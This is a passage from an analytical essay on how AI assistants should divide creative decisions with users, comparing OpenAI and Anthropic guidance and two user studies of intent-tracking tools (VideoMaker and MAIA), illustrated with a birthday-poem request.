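OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis. Its examples involve topics such as taxes and where to get a dog. The ban would presumably cover an assistant that put its political views into a birthday poem. It is less clear that the ban covers an assistant that puts tomatoes in every poem, since a habit from training can steer people without any agenda.

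When nothing in the conversation settles a choice, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that users have roughly the preferences of "an average, reasonable human being". This fits awkwardly with the aim of delightful surprise, because the average person would probably want a tender, rhyming poem, and the instruction to be creative steers the assistant away from writing one. The two are compatible if the average person likes to be surprised, which is plausible for podcast names but less so for verse about a widowed mother.

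Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. These conditions don't apply to a request for a birthday poem, where a mistake might only mean a dull poem.

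Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" would be too literal, since they may want several. Rewriting the argument of an essay when someone asks for better flow would be too liberal, since they probably don't want the content changed. Claude should also respect standards the person wouldn't think to mention, and let people decide matters within their own lives even when it disagrees. But it shouldn't assume too much about what someone "really" wants. An assistant that decided the daughter really needed an elegy for her father would break this last rule, even if the elegy were good.

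Both companies want the assistant to infer unstated wishes, leave alone what the user didn't ask it to change, and accept the user's decision after voicing any doubts. They differ more on when to ask the user questions. In OpenAI's example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The good reply asks whether the card should be romantic or funny and whether there are memories to include. OpenAI marks a finished but generic card as a bad reply.

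By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (1 September 2026), which contains the model's standing instructions for Anthropic's apps, states that when Claude asks questions, it "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification".

The daughter's request closely resembles the one for the Valentine's card. Going by these passages, ChatGPT should reply with questions, and Claude should write a poem first. The two differ less in practice, because OpenAI also says the assistant should usually make an attempt and can ask questions at the same time. OpenAI seems to treat the card as an exception because, unlike the bakery's tweet, it is hardly worth reading without private details.

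OpenAI holds that good creative work is specific and avoids cliché, though it also tells the assistant to respect individual tastes. Askell and Carlsmith's list of what to consider in a request covers the person's immediate wishes, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, but includes no view of what good writing is like. Anthropic's taste is easier to see in narrower instructions, such as those steering Claude away from purple gradients on web pages.

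Sometimes the AI company overrules both the user and the assistant. Anthropic regards known characters as protected and forbids Claude to draw them. In its sample exchange, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog that their son loves. Claude declines to draw Sonic and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. The ban ruled out Sonic but left the replacement open. The parent can reject the axolotl, but Claude could have asked in one line what else the boy likes.

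### Keeping what the person has confirmed

For a poem, an assistant may only need to interpret the request sensibly. In a longer project, the person makes hundreds of decisions, and the assistant also has to keep track of which ones are final.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, interviewed 12 people who make videos with AI. They generally wanted the AI to be more involved, but disagreed about how much initiative it should take. Some wanted it to ask questions when they had no clear direction, while more experienced creators wanted a "senior assistant director" who would spot problems unprompted. Three experts who helped with the design also noticed that a chat mixes firm decisions with loose inspiration. A creator might insist that the hero must learn to understand music again after going deaf, and also mention the atmosphere of *Blade Runner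 2049*. Nothing in a long chat marks the first as a commitment and the second as a hint.

The researchers built a program called VideoMaker, which keeps the commitments in a separate, editable list. Each item, called a seed, is something the creator has confirmed and wants to keep. The AI can fill in whatever the seeds leave open. It can also propose new seeds, even without being asked if the creator hasn't added detail for a long time. A proposal joins the list only if the creator accepts it.

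In the running example, a young composer finds a box of cassette tapes after his mother's death. VideoMaker turns this idea into seeds such as "young composer", "mother has died" and "discovers old cassette tapes", then drafts a script. If the death closes off the story too early, the creator can change that seed to "mother has been missing for years", and the AI reworks the plot around it. The process has six stages, from the first idea to the final edit, and the creator can revise seeds during the middle four. By the storyboard, each shot has its own seeds.

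Thirty people aged 18 to 26 each made two short videos, one with VideoMaker and one with an ordinary workspace for chatting and generating images and video. They had 30 minutes for each. On seven-point scales, they rated VideoMaker higher for preserving their intent (5.33 against 3.90, $p$ = .046). They also rated it higher on average for letting them negotiate how much initiative the AI took (5.33 against 4.13), but that difference wasn't significant ($p$ = .056). The gaps are similar, at 1.43 and 1.20 points, and the $p$-values fall just either side of the usual threshold, so these results don't show that VideoMaker helped preserve intent but did nothing for negotiating initiative.

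In the interviews, 17 of the 30 participants said the seeds helped them keep their direction. But features that people had excluded sometimes came back in later shots, and changes to one part of a video spread to others. One participant complained that "after changing shot B, shot A also changed on its own". Another found that at some stages the program's "creativity outweighs controllability". So the creators had the authority to decide, but the program didn't reliably carry out their decisions. Better video models would probably fix some of this, but a list of things to keep may also be a poor place to record things to leave out.

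Jin and colleagues didn't test the seeds separately. VideoMaker also had a library of story structures, a reference guide to camera language and a staged workflow, which the ordinary workspace lacked. Three experts gave the VideoMaker films about 5.3 out of 7 for realising the creator's confirmed intent, but they didn't rate the films from the ordinary workspace, so that score has no baseline. Twelve participants thought VideoMaker suited complicated stories better, but that the ordinary workspace was less cumbersome for simple ideas, which would include a birthday poem.

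The rule has a more basic weakness for someone like the daughter, because it lets the AI decide anything she hasn't confirmed. The seeds from her request would be a short poem, her mother and a seventieth birthday. She hasn't mentioned her father's death, so it wouldn't be a seed, and the AI would be free to joke about her parents growing old together.

### Approving what the assistant adds

*MAIA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps people without art training write a brief for a human artist, while leaving them to decide what goes into it. One participant wanted to show a laid-off truck driver as "a ghost in his own machine" but hadn't specified the medium, size or colours. An ordinary chatbot might invent these details, whereas MAIA may suggest a visual element but treats it as a guess until the user approves it.

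The program tracks eight aspects of the picture, including lighting, composition, purpose and size, and gives each one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unaddressed | Nobody has said anything about it yet |
| Inferred | The AI has made a guess that the user hasn't approved |
| Explicit | The user stated it or confirmed it |
| Discretion | The user leaves it to the artist |

MAIA asks up to two main questions at a time, each with at least five options and room for a different answer. It can write the final brief only when each of the five visual aspects is either explicit or left to the artist. A separate checking agent reviews MAIA's analysis before MAIA replies to the user. In 4 of the 14 sessions with surviving logs, the checker sent something back for faults that included unapproved guesses and attempts to fill in what the user had left to the artist.

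The "discretion" label is the best idea in either tool, because it separates choices the person has no preference about from those they haven't thought to mention. Once someone has left the lighting to the artist, MAIA shouldn't ask about it again. But the label works partly because a human artist will read the brief, use their own judgement and ask about anything odd. If the daughter leaves the rhyme scheme to the assistant, it will use its default style.

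Sixteen people tried MAIA and an ordinary chatbot that used the same language model. They wrote one brief for a book illustration and one for a club's promotional art. They rated how well each system supported their thinking, and MAIA averaged 6.02 out of 7 and the chatbot 4.33, a large and significant difference. Ratings of how well the brief matched the person's vision were 5.44 for MAIA and 5.06 for the chatbot, but that difference wasn't significant. Feelings of ownership hardly differed. One participant said "I only care about the final result" and didn't mind whether the brief felt like their own.

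There is good evidence that MAIA helped people think of things they would have missed, but little evidence that requiring their approval brought the brief closer to what they wanted. The study had only 16 participants, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. The commissions were imaginary, and nobody saw a finished picture. Three professional artists rated a sample of briefs from four participants and found that they had become easier to carry out, by 3.19 points with MAIA and 1.78 with the chatbot. That result is encouraging, but four participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

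Approval takes time, and some of Wang and colleagues' participants disliked the long waits or wanted to type in details directly. Approval also protects users less than it seems to, because a tired user can approve several guesses in a row, and people often accept what an AI offers, as many did with the rewrites in Maier and colleagues' experiment.

### Four grounds for a rule

These instructions and tools leave a choice to the user or the assistant for different reasons. Four come up repeatedly: whose project it is, how far along the work is, how clearly the user has given the assistant freedom, and how easily someone can undo the choice.

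**Whose project it is.** The daughter's name will be on the card, so she should be able to overrule the assistant about anything in it. The case for restraint rests on this right, as does Askell and Carlsmith's respect for decisions within a person's own life. But people who have the right to decide don't always want to. The participant who cared only about the final result owned the project and was happy to let someone else make the decisions. Ownership therefore determines who has the last word, but it is a much weaker guide to who should write the first draft.

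**The stage of the work.** Some VideoMaker users suggested that the AI should offer varied ideas at first, then switch to an "intent-preserving mode" once they had chosen a direction. Jin and colleagues recommend something similar but haven't tested it. The idea is consistent with the experience of painters who liked PaintCopilot's suggestions while exploring but found them a nuisance later.

A user's latest message is a better guide to how much is settled than the number of drafts, because people reconsider earlier choices. By her second draft, the daughter had asked for a funny poem about the garden and got one, so a program that counted drafts might have fixed the comic tone just before she remembered whose tomatoes grew there. "Fix the last line" means that she has nearly finished, while "what if it were about the tomatoes?" means that she has started again.

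**How explicit the permission is.** An assistant has the clearest basis for making a choice when the user hands it over, as in "You choose the rhyme scheme." MAIA's discretion label gives people a way to do this. Most requests are less explicit. When people leave something out, VideoMaker treats the omission as permission, MAIA treats it as something still to settle, and OpenAI's assistant is supposed to assume an average preference. All three approaches are sometimes wrong. For example, VideoMaker's is risky when people have strong preferences they haven't mentioned, and MAIA's is tedious for people who don't mind how the detail is settled.

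**How easily a choice can be undone.** OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, mainly with things like deleting files in mind. The same reasoning suggests that an assistant can be bolder with a poem than with a printed sign. But people can only undo a choice they have noticed. Suppose the assistant makes a choice that suits the user with probability $p$. If the choice is wrong, she notices with probability $n$ and loses $u$ points correcting it. Otherwise, it stays in the finished work and she loses $L$. Her average loss is

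$$(1-p)\,\big[\,n\,u + (1-n)\,L\,\big]$$

In the invented points from the earlier comparison of replies, the right poem was worth 100, and the user lost 10 by answering a question and 15 by explaining a correction and reading a new draft. Suppose $L$ is 100 and $p$ is 80%. If she notices every wrong choice, her average loss is 3 points, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. If she notices only half of them, her average loss is 11.5, which is more than she would lose by answering a question. If the assistant points out the choice below the poem and she then notices nine times in ten, her average loss falls to 4.7, less than half the loss from a question.

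How easily people can undo a choice depends on the product as well as the medium. In VideoMaker, participants could change any shot, but the change might alter another shot, and there was no version history to return to.

### Four requests

Here is what each ground recommends for four requests:

| Request | Whose project | Stage | Latitude | Undoing a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthday poem | The daughter's | Early, so try things | None stated | Easy until she gives her mother the card |
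| A novelist's chapter edit | The novelist's | Late, so change little | Only the edit she asked for | Easy once, tedious two hundred times |
| A brand's logo | The company's | Early, so try things | Depends on who grants it | Easy on screen, expensive on signs |
| "Surprise me" | The person's | Early, so try things | Wide | Easy if they see it before anyone else |

The daughter's ownership of the poem seems to be a reason for restraint, while the early stage and the ease of undoing changes are reasons for a bold attempt. These reasons mostly stop conflicting if ownership means having the final say. The assistant can write about the tomatoes without asking, as long as the daughter can easily reject them. It can't do the same with her father's death, because it has no way to guess that he died. A joke about old couples also couldn't be taken back once it reached the party. These cases partly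 support OpenAI's exception for the Valentine's card, though the assistant can send a draft along with its question.

The novelist asks the assistant to tighten a chapter of a nearly finished book. She has an established voice, and one scene repeats "and" eleven times on purpose. Three of the grounds favor leaving that scene alone. She can reject any tracked change with a click, but that is a weak reason to make an edit when there are hundreds of them. If the assistant makes 200 changes and she spends ten seconds on each, checking them takes more than half an hour, and she may well stop reading carefully before the end.

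Both companies' guidance therefore implies that the assistant should cut only where the prose is clearly slack and put larger ideas in a note, such as opening the chapter with its second scene. If she had written "be ruthless", the assistant could cut much more, but it still wouldn't have permission to change who dies.

The person making a request may not have the authority to grant creative latitude. Suppose a junior employee at a café chain asks for a summer version of its logo and adds "go wild". The employee probably can't authorize a change to the chain's official green, so the chain's ownership of the colour should take precedence over the employee's permission. Under OpenAI's levels of authority, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so the green would be protected if the chain had built the design tool itself and put the colour in its instructions. In an ordinary chat, the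 assistant wouldn't know that the green was official. It could show some wild versions and one that keeps the existing colours, and say which is which.

The assistant should also become more cautious as the job proceeds. Rejecting twenty sketches wastes little, but a mistake on forty shop signs would be expensive. Contrary to the usual advice about asking early, the assistant can explore freely at first and should insist on approval just before it produces the files for the printer. MAIA's questions about size and purpose would be well worth the time at that point.

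"Surprise me" is the clearest way for a user to leave the choices to the assistant, and it makes the rule that the user must approve every addition unworkable. If the assistant asks the daughter whether she would like a poem in the voice of her mother's tomato plants, it spoils the surprise. Assuming she has average preferences doesn't work either, because she asked for something other than the obvious poem. The assistant should make the choices itself and let her judge the finished poem.

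Her permission doesn't override anything she ruled out earlier in the conversation, and it applies only to this poem, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as a standing preference for odd poems. It also gives the assistant no information about her father. If she will read the poem privately first, the assistant can risk writing without that information, since the worst likely result is a draft that upsets her and that no one else sees. If the poem will go straight into an e-card to her mother, the assistant should first ask what to avoid. She can answer that without learning what the surprise will be.
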